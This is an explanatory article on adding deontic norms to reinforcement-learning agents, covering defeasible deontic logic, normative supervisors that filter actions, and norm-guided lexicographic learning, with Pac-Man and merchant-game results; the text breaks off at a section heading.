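# Deontic constraints on reinforcement learning: normative supervisors, norm-guided learning and obligations over Markov decision processes

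## What does a norm ask of an agent that learns from rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Programs that learned this way have beaten the world champion at Go and play the strategy game StarCraft II at grandmaster level. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Research on deontic constraints combines the two, aiming for agents that earn reward while following legal, social or ethical rules. Neufeld (2023) argues in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a self-driving car that disobeyed traffic law would be of almost no use. Nearly all the tests so far have used much smaller settings, such as versions of Pac-Man and simulated robot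 arms.

### Rewards, policies and values

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the set A(s) of actions available in each state s, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, draws a small MDP in which one action has a 5% chance of moving the agent to a new state and a 95% chance of leaving it where it is. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the agent's history affects them only if the state records it.

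A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. The value of a policy from state s is the reward the agent can expect to collect by following it from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over all chance outcomes, r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the sum. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the same expected sum for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

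An agent that knew every probability and reward could calculate these numbers. Most learning agents do not, so they estimate. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives R(s, a) and lands in s′. It then sets

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. The bracket holds the gap between what the agent has just learned the action to be worth and what it thought before, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, fixes how much of that gap it closes. During training the agent also takes a random action now and then, since otherwise it might never find out that an unpromising route pays well. In large environments a table with one entry for each state and action grows unmanageable,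 and designers replace it with a formula over features of the situation, such as the distance to some object.

In an invented example, a hospital robot carries supplies from a store room to a ward by one of two corridors. The short corridor gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot blocks a patient there and gets 0. The long corridor always gives a reward of 6, and the robot never blocks anybody in it. Each trip involves a single decision, so the discount factor has no effect and the Q-values are average rewards: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for the short corridor and 6 for the long one.

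A robot that learns by Q-learning, with α = 0.1 and initial estimates of zero, estimates the value of the short corridor as 1 after one clear trip and 1.9 after two. If it blocks a patient on the third trip, the estimate falls to 1.71. Over many trips, the estimate rises until it fluctuates around 9, while the estimate for the long corridor rises to 6. The trained robot takes the short corridor every time and blocks a patient on about one trip in ten.

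Those figures contain no information about the patient. The 0 shows only that the robot earned nothing, which would also happen if its battery were flat. To state a norm, one has to add labels to the model. Labels are atomic statements that hold in a state, and a labelled MDP has a function L that gives each state its set of labels. For example, the state in which the robot stands in someone's way has the label "patient blocked", and the state in which it rolls down an empty corridor does not. Alcaraz points out that a designer need not write the labels in advance, because the system can compute them from what the agent observes on entering a state. This helps when there are too many states to list, but it also makes the norm depend on how good those observations are.

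### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Neufeld treats a norm as a rule with a trigger and a target. The conditional obligation O(A | B) means that the target A is obligatory when the trigger B is true. For example, O(lock | night) is the duty to lock the door at night. When night falls, we can drop the condition and conclude that locking the door is obligatory now, a step logicians call factual detachment. A prohibition is an obligation with a negated target, F(A | B) = O(¬A | B), where ¬ means "not". The hospital's rule that robots must not block patients is the prohibition F(patient blocked), which has no trigger because it holds everywhere.

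An agent violates O(A | B) when B is true and A is not. One can check a duty like wearing a helmet whenever one rides a bicycle at each step of the agent's run, and a single bad step is a violation. A duty to do the shopping at some point after being asked needs a different test, because no single moment settles it. The definition gives an odd result for the robot, which breaks no norm on nine out of ten trips through the short corridor and breaks one on the tenth, although it makes the same choice each time. The definition covers only what happened, so it doesn't settle whether the robot was wrong to accept the risk.

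Something is weakly permitted when no norm prohibits it, P(A | B) = ¬O(¬A | B), and strongly permitted when an explicit norm makes an exception to a prohibition or an obligation. Suppose the hospital, which generally prohibits robots from blocking corridors, adds that a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre may block one. The new rule lifts the prohibition for blood deliveries only. The simplest deontic logics cannot include both rules without contradiction, because together the rules imply that not blocking is both obligatory and not obligatory. Researchers therefore use defeasible rules, which give way to a stronger rule or an exception. Nobody can violate either kind of permission, since a person who is allowed into a room, for example, may stay outside.

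Regulative norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Constitutive norms, or counts-as rules, connect what an agent can observe to the terms in which people write rules. They have the form "in context C, X counts as Y", an idea from the philosopher John Searle. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as theft unless the person is the manager. In the hospital, a constitutive norm might be that stopping within a metre of an occupied bed counts as blocking a patient.

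Neufeld uses an example about medical records to show why constitutive norms matter for compliance. One norm forbids violating patient privacy, and a constitutive norm adds that opening a certain file counts as violating it. An agent that opens the file breaks the prohibition, but this follows only from the two norms together, since the prohibition does not mention files. Neufeld therefore asks agents to comply with a normative system, meaning the constitutive norms, the regulative norms and some way of settling conflicts between them, rather than with each rule separately.

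### Duties that begin with a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when another obligation is violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of someone who promises to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if she breaks the promise. Law has many similar cases, such as damages for breach of contract.

They have nonetheless troubled logicians for decades. The best-known puzzle, James William Forrester's "gentle murder" of 1984, has three premises: Smith ought not to murder Jones; if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to murder him gently; and Smith murders Jones. All three can be true together, and the sensible conclusion is that Smith, since he is going to murder Jones anyway, ought at least to do it gently.

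Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, derives a contradiction from these two sentences. It holds that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory, and that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. Since Smith does murder Jones, the second sentence obliges him to murder gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, so Smith is obliged to murder, which the first sentence forbids. The result was alarming because the rules that lead to it are "apparently innocuous", as Robinson (2010) puts it in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*. Hector-Neri Castañeda called it the deepest paradox of deontic logic in a 1985 talk, and it is still disputed. Joaquin argues in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* that the puzzle is ill-formulated.

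Someone who builds agents doesn't have to settle that dispute, but still needs a logic in which the broken duty stays in force while the second one takes effect. Neufeld also distinguishes two readings of such pairs. On the compensatory reading, obeying the second norm makes up for breaking the first, so an agent may break the first as often as it likes if it obeys the second each time. On the sub-ideal reading, the agent should never have broken the first norm, and obeying the second only keeps a bad situation from getting worse. Gentle murder clearly fits the sub-ideal reading.

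### Why a penalty does not amount to a norm

The obvious way to teach the robot the hospital's rule is to penalize it for breaking the rule, but whether this works depends on how much the robot gains by doing so and how often patients are in the way. Let c be the penalty each time it blocks a patient. The short corridor is then worth 9 − 0.1c. A penalty of 20 reduces this to 7, which is still more than the other route's 6, so the robot keeps blocking patients as often as before. It changes route only when c exceeds 30. If the ward becomes impatient and the reward for a clear run through the short corridor rises from 10 to 20, the threshold rises to 120. If the reward stays at 10 but patients turn up on only one trip in a hundred, the threshold is 390. The hospital's norm is the same in all these cases.

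Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, ran something close to this comparison on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid with a forbidden centre cell. The arm plans its moves and does not learn them from reward, but the contrast carries over. One version ignored the law, a second added a fixed cost for each predicted violation to the cost of a plan, and a third discarded any action that it predicted would break the law. Each version ran 400 episodes:

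| Version of the agent | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of the forbidden cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Pays a fixed cost per violation | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards illegal actions | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The agent penalized for violations remained almost as successful but broke the rule in more than half of its runs. It faced only one penalty, equivalent to losing half a cell's width of progress, and a larger one would presumably have moved its results towards those in the third row. The agent in the third row also broke the rule at times. Much of this came from errors in perceiving where the cube was, since a version with access to the true positions followed the rule 93% of the time.

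A very large penalty works for a single prohibition when a harmless alternative is always available. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, grants that making a car obey one speed limit in isolation might be simple. Other researchers have computed how heavily to weight the penalties so that the best policy for the combined reward also breaks no norm, but their proof assumes that a policy that breaks no norm exists. When none exists, huge penalties have strange effects. If c is a million and the robot has a one in 100,000 chance of blocking somebody in the long corridor, its best policy is never to leave the store room.

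A fixed penalty also has trouble representing the structure of norms, which Neufeld's dissertation illustrates with a traffic rule. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. To apply this rule, a system must represent that turning right counts as proceeding, since otherwise the permission would not be an exception to anything. It also needs some account of "safe", for instance that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. A single number attached to "proceeding at red" cannot encode any of this. It also cannot encode what should happen after a violation. A robot that blocks patients receives the same penalty whether it then backs out and alerts a nurse or stays where it is, just as a single penalty for murder would treat the gentle murderer and the brutal one alike.

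Rewards may still be able to produce the right behaviour. The reward depends on the state and the action, so a designer could write a separate number for every case, exceptions included, as long as the state records the relevant facts. But the designer would first have to know which actions comply in which states, which is what reasoning about norms determines. Neufeld argues that nobody can list the violations by hand when there are many states and the normative system is intricate. The rewards would also be hard to audit, because a designer who later finds the agent misbehaving would have only the learned values to inspect, not an explicit rule.

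*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses reward to define an agent's mission and norms to limit how the agent may carry it out. Its example is a home-care robot that earns reward for finishing three chores quickly: reminding a person to take her medication, helping her in and out of the shower, and making breakfast. Under the norms, breakfast follows the shower on most days, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over her coffee.

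Researchers have tried three main ways of adding norms to a learning agent. The first filters the agent's actions. A module uses the norms and the current state to work out which actions comply, and removes the rest before the agent chooses. The second trains the agent on the norms as a second objective alongside its task, so that it can plan to avoid violations. The third derives obligations from the values of the agent's possible courses of action. It uses STIT logic, a logic of what agents bring about, and holds that an agent ought to bring about whatever its best available course of action guarantees.

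## How does a normative supervisor filter an agent's actions?

A filter that checks each action before an agent takes it needs a logic that handles exceptions and priorities and that a computer can evaluate quickly. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) attaches such a filter to an already trained game-playing agent. The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which co-author Guido Governatori had helped develop.

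### Defeasible deontic logic

A theory in this logic consists of facts, constitutive rules, regulative rules and a superiority relation, which lists the pairs of rules in which one beats the other. Each rule has conditions to the left of an arrow and a single conclusion to the right. The arrow shows how strong the rule is:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. A sparrow is a bird.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it. A bird flies.
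- A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion. If the bird is a penguin, we can no longer conclude that it flies.

A letter after the arrow shows whether the conclusion is about what is (C) or what ought to be (O). The duty to lock the door at night is written "night ⇒O lock", and a prohibition has a negated conclusion. A strong permission is a defeater, since it only prevents a prohibition from being derived.

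To prove that p is obligatory, the prover first finds a strict or defeasible rule that concludes p and whose conditions hold. It then collects every rule for the opposite conclusion. Finally, it rebuts each of these by showing that one of the rule's conditions fails or that a stronger rule for p also applies. If all three steps succeed, the prover records +∂O p. If the search for a proof fails, it records −∂O p. The signs +∂C p and −∂C p mark the same results for statements of fact.

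Take the hospital whose robots must not block corridors, except when they carry blood, and add an invented rule about fire alarms:

- c1: stopped, in corridor →C blocking
- r1: ⇒O ¬blocking
- r2: carrying blood ⇝O blocking
- r3: fire alarm ⇒O ¬blocking, where r3 beats r2

Suppose a robot is carrying linen down a corridor and there is no alarm. Rule r1 has no conditions, so it supplies the argument for the prohibition. The only opposing rule, r2, does not apply because the robot is not carrying blood, so the prohibition holds. If the robot stops, c1 adds the fact that it is blocking the corridor, which violates the prohibition.

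When the robot carries blood, rule r2 applies and no applicable rule beats it, so the prohibition cannot be proved and the robot may block the corridor. If the alarm also goes off, r3 applies and beats r2, so the prohibition returns. Carrying blood does not give the robot a duty to block the corridor, because r2 is a defeater and defeaters cannot establish conclusions. If r2 were a defeasible rule ranked above r1, every robot carrying blood would have to block the corridor.

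The logic also gives a sensible answer to the gentle murder puzzle. The two norms are written as "⇒O ¬murder" and "murder ⇒O gentle", and the facts include that Smith murders Jones. Nothing opposes the first rule, so Smith's duty not to murder stays in force after he has broken it. The condition of the second rule holds, so he also has a duty to be gentle. This avoids the contradiction that arises in standard deontic logic, because each obligation needs its own regulative rule and no rule obliges Smith to murder.

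Proof time grows linearly with the size of the theory. The logic also has a working prover, the open-source program SPINdle, which is rare among deontic logics.

### One decision in the maze

The 2021 tests used a version of Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. A food pellet earns 10 points and each step costs 1. Clearing the maze earns 500 points, while colliding with a ghost ends the game and loses 500 points. Two power pellets make the ghosts "scared" temporarily, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The norm forbids eating ghosts. Other researchers had already used it to test a different method. The highest possible score is 2,170 without the norm and 1,370 with it.

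Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is two cells north, at (2,5). A front-end translator turns the agent's data into facts recording both positions and that the ghost is scared. A back-end translator turns the norms into rules, here "⇒O ¬eat". That rule cannot yet exclude any action, because the agent's actions are North, South, East, West and Stop, and none is called "eat".

Constitutive norms have to close the gap. Moving north would take Pac-Man to (2,4), next to the ghost, and the ghost might step into the same cell. The supervisor errs on the side of caution and treats that possibility as eating. One rule therefore states that a ghost at (2,5) is in Pac-Man's north range when he is at (2,3). Another passes the prohibition down to the move:

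scared, in north range, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬North

SPINdle first derives that the ghost is in range to the north, then that Pac-Man must not eat it, and finally that he must not go north. The supervisor removes North and returns the remaining actions to the policy, which picks the one with the highest Q-value. If the Q-values were 700 for North, 650 for East and 600 for Stop, Pac-Man would go east. The agent's learned values do not change. Neufeld calls this method online compliance checking.

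If every action is forbidden, the supervisor ranks the actions by how badly they break the norms and returns the least bad. It also writes a violation report, a time-stamped file that describes the state of the game. A designer can read these reports and change the norms without retraining the agent, which is the main practical advantage over putting the norms into the reward.

### The Pac-Man tests

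Neufeld and colleagues used two trained policies. The "safe" policy came from a training method that does not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so the policy avoids both. The "hungry" policy learned to hunt scared ghosts. The "vegan" norm forbids eating any ghost, and the "vegetarian" norm forbids eating only the blue one. Each row of the table gives the results of 100 games.

| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
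|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian with added norm | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor stopped the hungry policy from eating any ghosts. The policy's win rate rose from 87% to 92%, but a difference that small could be chance in batches of 100 games, so the safer conclusion is that the norm did not reduce wins. The average score fell by 292 points, somewhat less than the 340 points that the unsupervised agent had been earning from eating 1.7 ghosts a game.

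The vegetarian game still produced a violation, and the reports helped explain how this could happen. In one kind of case, Pac-Man is in a dead end and the scared blue ghost is at the only way out, so moving and standing still both risk eating it. In the other, Pac-Man and the blue ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The ghost is not scared when Pac-Man chooses his move, so no rule forbids the move, and even a perfect reasoner would allow it given the facts at that point. The game then makes the ghost scared before deciding who eats whom, and Pac-Man eats it.

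From the reports, Neufeld and colleagues identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They labelled these places "danger" and added the norm "⇒O ¬enter danger", with constitutive rules that count a move as entering danger when it leads there and a ghost is nearby. Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. He had eaten only one before the change, so the test shows how a designer can use the reports more than it shows how well the new norm works.

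*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, used 1,000 games per test and an agent trained on 250 games instead of 100. The supervised hungry policy no longer had a perfect vegan record. It ate 0.023 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts a game, 43 in all, compared with 0.87 of each colour without the supervisor. It won 90.7% of its games, compared with 90.9% unsupervised. In the vegetarian game it ate no blue ghosts even without the danger norm, probably because the better-trained agent had less reason to enter the awkward places.

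Neufeld and colleagues proved that the vegan norm leaves Pac-Man without a compliant action in only two situations: when scared ghosts close in on both sides of him in a corridor or corner, and when one traps him in a dead end. Nearly all the reports described the first situation, and the second came up once in 2,000 games, so the 43 ghosts he ate were not the result of reasoning errors. SPINdle was fast enough for the game, averaging 1.1 milliseconds per query on a laptop, although the slowest query took 97 milliseconds.

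Pac-Man could avoid these traps by never eating a power pellet, since the ghosts would never be scared and he does not need the pellets to win. Neufeld and colleagues tried this by declaring the power pellets' cells dangerous. The agent ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games. When they extended the ban to the regions around the power pellets, which also contained food, the agent could not win.

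The 13.9% is the paper's most informative result. The ban creates new dead ends, but it also exposes a weakness in the method. The agent learned its Q-values when it could walk over the power pellets, so they are high for routes that the supervisor has closed. When the supervisor removes the best action, the second best is sometimes Stop. Pac-Man then stands still until the situation changes, and a ghost may reach him first. Enforcing the vegan norm had little effect on performance because the norm rarely interfered with the routes the agent had learned. Neufeld notes that in a smaller version of the maze, even the ban on eating ghosts made wins and scores fall sharply.

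Two further tests added strong permissions. Under an "all-or-nothing" rule, Pac-Man had to avoid ghosts until he had eaten one, after which he could eat them freely. The current positions did not show whether he had already eaten a ghost, so the supervisor stored a lasting fact, "violated", and a defeater used it to lift the prohibition. In 1,000 games Pac-Man committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. Under a narrower rule, eating a ghost permitted him to eat only ghosts of that colour again, and he committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts.

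Neufeld and colleagues call these violation rates significantly higher than in the plain vegan game. They suggest that points from permitted ghosts drew the learner into situations where it could not avoid eating a forbidden one. However, the plain game had 43 violations, and a difference of 12 or 14 in 1,000 games could easily be chance, so this test does not establish their explanation, though it is plausible.

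They also tried a contrary-to-duty norm, under which Pac-Man must stand still if he eats any ghost. They tested it on a single recorded state, not a batch of games. Every action in that state broke the vegan norm, and when they reran the supervisor with the new rule, it recommended only Stop.

### What counts as a violation

The supervisor of 2021 and 2022 removed an action only when SPINdle could prove that very action forbidden. The condition sounds natural, but it misses simple cases. Suppose breaking the law is forbidden and jaywalking counts as breaking the law:

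- ⇒O ¬break law
- jaywalk →C break law

These rules establish that a jaywalker breaks the law, but neither is a regulative rule about jaywalking, so they do not prove O(¬jaywalk) and the supervisor would let the agent jaywalk. To prevent this, the designers rewrote the second rule as "O(¬break law) ⇒O ¬jaywalk", so that the prohibition on breaking the law triggers a prohibition on jaywalking. The Pac-Man rule about moving north has the same form.

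In 2024 Neufeld showed that this technique fails for obligations. In the example, a simulated merchant carries wood and ore across a map to a market. When bandits attack, the merchant can fight, try to escape or unload the goods. Suppose a norm obliges a merchant under attack to negotiate, and both unloading and singing count as negotiating. The supervisor should then remove every action except unloading and singing.

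To remove fighting, the old supervisor has to prove O(¬fight). It can derive this only from an obligation to perform some other action, since the agent performs one action at a time and an obligation to do one thing forbids all the rest. So the designer writes "O(negotiate) ⇒O unload" and, treating singing the same way, "O(negotiate) ⇒O sing". Each rule forbids the action the other requires, so the rules conflict even though the norm is consistent. If the designer leaves both rules out, nothing excludes fighting. The merchant's actual duty is to unload or sing, which the old translation cannot express.

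The 2024 definition changes the test. For each action, the supervisor adds the fact that the agent performs it and then looks for a duty that has not been met:

viol(s, a) = { ¬l : +∂O l and −∂C l }

Here l is any atomic statement or its negation. A violation occurs when l is obligatory and the prover cannot derive that l holds. An action complies when the set of violations is empty. For the merchant under attack, "negotiate" is obligatory whatever he does. If he unloads or sings, a constitutive rule derives "negotiate" and he meets the obligation. If he fights, "negotiate" cannot be derived, so he violates the norm. The designer can now write every constitutive norm in the obvious way, with the action on the left and what it counts as on the right.

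Under this definition, an agent meets the duty not to break the law only if the prover can derive "¬break law", and walking along the pavement is not enough to derive it. The theory therefore needs a default such as "⇒C ¬break law", which the strict rule about jaywalking overrides when it applies. Without this default, every action would violate the prohibition. Neufeld's dissertation uses a default of this kind for a merchant who must be environmentally friendly. His conduct counts as friendly unless he does something, such as deforestation, that counts as the opposite.

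The dissertation had already set out both tests in 2023, as alternative designs for the supervisor's reasoner, and compared how much computation they need. The old test calls the prover once per state as long as some action complies, while the new test calls it once for every available action. The old test therefore usually needs less computation, and it is adequate when all the norms are prohibitions, as in vegan Pac-Man. So the Pac-Man results still stand, but they provide no evidence about duties that an agent can meet in several ways.

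### Working out the answers in advance

Calling the prover at every step is practical for a trained agent, but it requires a lot of computation if the agent consults the norms during training, which can take thousands or millions of games. Many of these calls are redundant. The verdict on an action depends only on the labels that the norms mention, so two states that agree on those labels get the same verdict.

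Neufeld's normative filter uses this. Before training, a program runs the prover on every combination of an action and a subset of the labels that occur in the norms, and stores the number of violations in a table. The agent then looks up this number instead of running the prover. Online compliance checking works as before, since the compliant actions are those with an entry of zero.

Neufeld tested the filter on the merchant game, where the agent had to stay out of dangerous areas and negotiate if bandits attacked. Building the table took 484 milliseconds. Training for 500 episodes (single crossings of the map) then took 3.34 milliseconds instead of 733, and training for 3,000 took 20.85 instead of 4,542, a reduction of about 99.5% in both cases. At these rates, the time saved exceeds the time spent building the table after roughly 330 episodes.

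The merchant's norms mention only two labels, "at danger" and "attacked", so the table has to cover four combinations for each action. Each additional label doubles the number of combinations, to about a million with 20 labels and more than a billion with 30. If each proof took a millisecond and the agent had five actions, building the table would take about an hour and a half for 20 labels and about two months for 30. Many combinations never occur, since a merchant cannot be in two cells at once. Neufeld notes that one could leave these out, but the published algorithm does not do so.

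How quickly this becomes a problem depends on which labels the designer chooses. The Pac-Man supervisor has a separate label for each position of each character, and a table over all combinations of those would be far too large. Labels relative to Pac-Man, such as "the blue ghost is in north range", would make the table much smaller. Two ghosts and five actions would need 10 of these labels, plus two for being scared, for a total of 4,096 combinations.

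The table has to be rebuilt whenever the norms change, and it contains only counts, without the proofs that explain them. Neufeld restores the violation reports by running the prover again whenever the agent takes an action with a count above zero, which adds a few calls.

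## What changes when the agent learns from the norms?

A supervisor that filters a finished policy steps in only when the agent is about to break a norm, and by then it may be too late to comply. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route leads through a private road it is not allowed to enter. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and the car has to turn round, although it could have taken public roads from the start. If the street leading to the private road is one-way, turning round is illegal too, so every action now breaks a norm even though the car broke none on the way there.

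Suppose that arriving earns a reward of 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the car is at a junction. It can arrive in two steps through the one-way street and the private road, or in three steps by public roads. The Q-values at the junction are 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the one-way street and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the public road. Entering a one-way street in the right direction is legal, so the supervisor removes nothing and the car takes the one-way street towards the private road.

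### A second reward for compliance

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, brings the norms into training. Norm-guided reinforcement learning leaves the task reward Rₓ as it is and adds a second reward:

R_N(s, a) = p if the norms forbid action a in state s, and 0 otherwise

During training, the supervisor runs the prover on the agent's chosen action and gives a penalty p, a negative number, if the prover derives a prohibition. It does not remove any actions. Neufeld calls an MDP with both the task reward and this penalty a compliance MDP.

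A policy is maximally compliant if no other policy has a higher expected sum of R_N from any state. With p = −1, that sum is minus the expected number of violations, with later violations discounted. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a maximally compliant policy, even if some violations are unavoidable. If there are several, the agent should follow the one that earns the most task reward.

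A maximally compliant agent may commit one violation to avoid several later. On one of Neufeld's maps, the simulated merchant can enter a dangerous area now or face a route that forces it through two such areas later, and the trained agent enters the first area. Discounting can reverse this choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps away count as 0.7 in total, so an agent would choose them over a single violation now. Alcaraz therefore advises a discount factor of 1 for violations when runs have a limited length.

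To find such a policy, the agent learns two sets of Q-values, Qₓ from the task reward and Q_N from the penalties. It combines them by thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. "Lexicographic" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In each state the agent

1. replaces every Q_N(s, a) by the smaller of Q_N(s, a) and a threshold C,
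2. keeps the actions for which this capped value is highest, and
3. takes the action with the highest Qₓ among those it has kept.

The threshold lets a designer accept a low level of expected violations. With p = −1 and C = −0.5, for example, all actions that lead to less than half a violation on average count as equally compliant. Neufeld sets C to 0. Since Q_N is never above 0, the threshold then has no effect and compliance takes absolute priority.

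At the end of the one-way street, the car can enter the private road or reverse, and Q_N is −1 for both. At the junction, Q_N is therefore 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 for the one-way street and 0 for the public road. The second step keeps only the public road, so the car takes it even though its Qₓ is lower.

The car has to learn these numbers by breaking the rules. Q-learning sets a state's value to that of its best action, so the estimate at the junction stays at 0 until the car has tried both illegal ways out of the street. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road the car would be committing the violations that the norms are meant to prevent.

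The task values also need care, because the update for Qₓ should assume the next action that the three steps would choose. Suppose another street is legal, but its short continuation crosses private land and its legal continuation is a long detour. Q_N for that street is 0, because the car can still comply. If the update for Qₓ assumes the best next action of any kind, the street's value is based on the illegal short cut. The car then picks the street, rules out the short cut and drives the detour, much as the filtered car did. The 2022 paper does not specify which next action it uses, but its claim that the method finds the best maximally compliant policy depends on that choice.

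### When the size of the penalty matters

Under lexicographic priority, any negative penalty gives the same result. Let v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on equal 1 at steps where the agent commits a violation and 0 otherwise. For any two penalties p and q:

V^π_{N,p}(s) = p · E[ v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + … ] = (p/q) · V^π_{N,q}(s)

Since p/q is positive, the policies that maximise one side also maximise the other.

The same argument applies to Q_N, so changing the penalty does not change which actions survive the second step. The third step does not use the penalty. This result depends on the threshold being 0. With a threshold of −0.5, an action with 0.2 expected violations passes if p = −1 and fails if p = −10.

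Neufeld also tests linear scalarization, in which the agent maximises Qₓ + w · Q_N for some positive weight w, and here the size of the penalty matters again. At the junction, with w = 1 and a penalty of size c, the one-way street is worth 9 − 0.9c and the public road 8.1. The car takes the illegal route whenever c is below 1, and this limit changes with the task reward, as it did for the hospital robot. Doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the weight, so someone still has to choose how heavily violations count against the task reward.

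Alcaraz objects to adding the values because an agent whose reward has no upper limit may always find a reward large enough to justify a violation. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation works no better, because a negative reward would rise to zero and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

Lexicographic priority also has a drawback, because no amount of task reward can make up for even the slightest increase in expected violations. If the hospital robot had a one in 100,000 chance of blocking somebody in the long corridor, it would stay in the store room, just as it would under an enormous penalty.

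### The 2022 experiments

Neufeld first used a Pac-Man maze of 5 by 3 cells, with one blue ghost, one power pellet and 11 food pellets. The highest possible score without eating the ghost is 599. The norm obliges Pac-Man to be benevolent at all times. Under two constitutive norms, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person is not benevolent. Together these norms forbid eating the ghost, as the vegan norm does, but the prover has to derive the prohibition. Each agent trained on 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games.

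| Agent | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Used with the ordinary agent, the supervisor prevented every violation but made the agent play much worse, as the ban on power pellets had done in the larger maze. The norm-guided agent won more games than the ordinary one and ate about a sixth as many ghosts. With the supervisor added, the norm-guided agent had the best results in the table, except that it ate one ghost. This happened in the known case where Pac-Man and the ghost reach the power pellet together.

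The norm-guided agent still ate 142 ghosts without the supervisor. The same policy ate only one with the supervisor, so nearly all of these violations were avoidable and the trained policy cannot have been maximally compliant. The theory describes the policy that learning approaches in the long run, and 9,000 games were presumably too few to reach it.

Each norm-guided row covers two agents, one lexicographic and one scalarized, which learned the same policy and had identical figures. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer either method. It also does not test the result about penalties, because Neufeld used a penalty of −1 throughout.

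The methods performed differently in the larger maze of the earlier tests, where the agents trained on 300 games and estimated Q-values from features. The lexicographic agent stayed in its starting position, where it could not break the norm, and Neufeld left it out of the results. In 1,000 games, the scalarized agent ate 34 ghosts, compared with 1,669 for the ordinary agent and 43 for the ordinary agent with a supervisor. The scalarized agent with a supervisor ate 21. These four agents each won between 90% and 92% of their games.

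Neufeld concludes that norm-guided learning works better than the supervisor alone, presumably because the learner avoids getting trapped between two scared ghosts. But the difference between 34 and 43 could easily be chance. The evidence for combining the two methods is stronger, since the difference between 21 and 43 is harder to attribute to chance.

Another test added a strong permission to eat the blue ghost. In the small maze, both norm-guided agents then matched the ordinary agent's results exactly, without anyone rewriting the penalties by hand. In the large maze, the permission covered only one of the two ghosts, and the scalarized agent ignored it. Its features recorded how many ghosts were within one step but not their colour, so it could not learn to treat them differently. When Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour, it averaged 0.81 blue ghosts a game but also ate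 20 forbidden orange ones over the 1,000 games. The ordinary agent with a supervisor ate no orange ghosts even with the original features, because the prover received each ghost's colour directly.

Someone has to choose such features by hand, and Neufeld doubts that this is feasible in complicated settings. Neural networks can learn them instead. *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schiehl, 2023) extended the method to deep reinforcement learning, which uses such networks to estimate Q-values. In a simplified Pac-Man, the agents complied with the norms and won most of their games, but they did not do as well in a more complex version.

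A norm-guided agent also has to train again when a norm changes, so it loses the supervisor's main practical advantage. The 2022 penalty is the same for every forbidden action, so the agent cannot distinguish a lesser violation from a greater one and therefore fails on contrary-to-duty norms. Neufeld fixed this in 2024 by also counting violations.

### Earlier sources of the ethical reward

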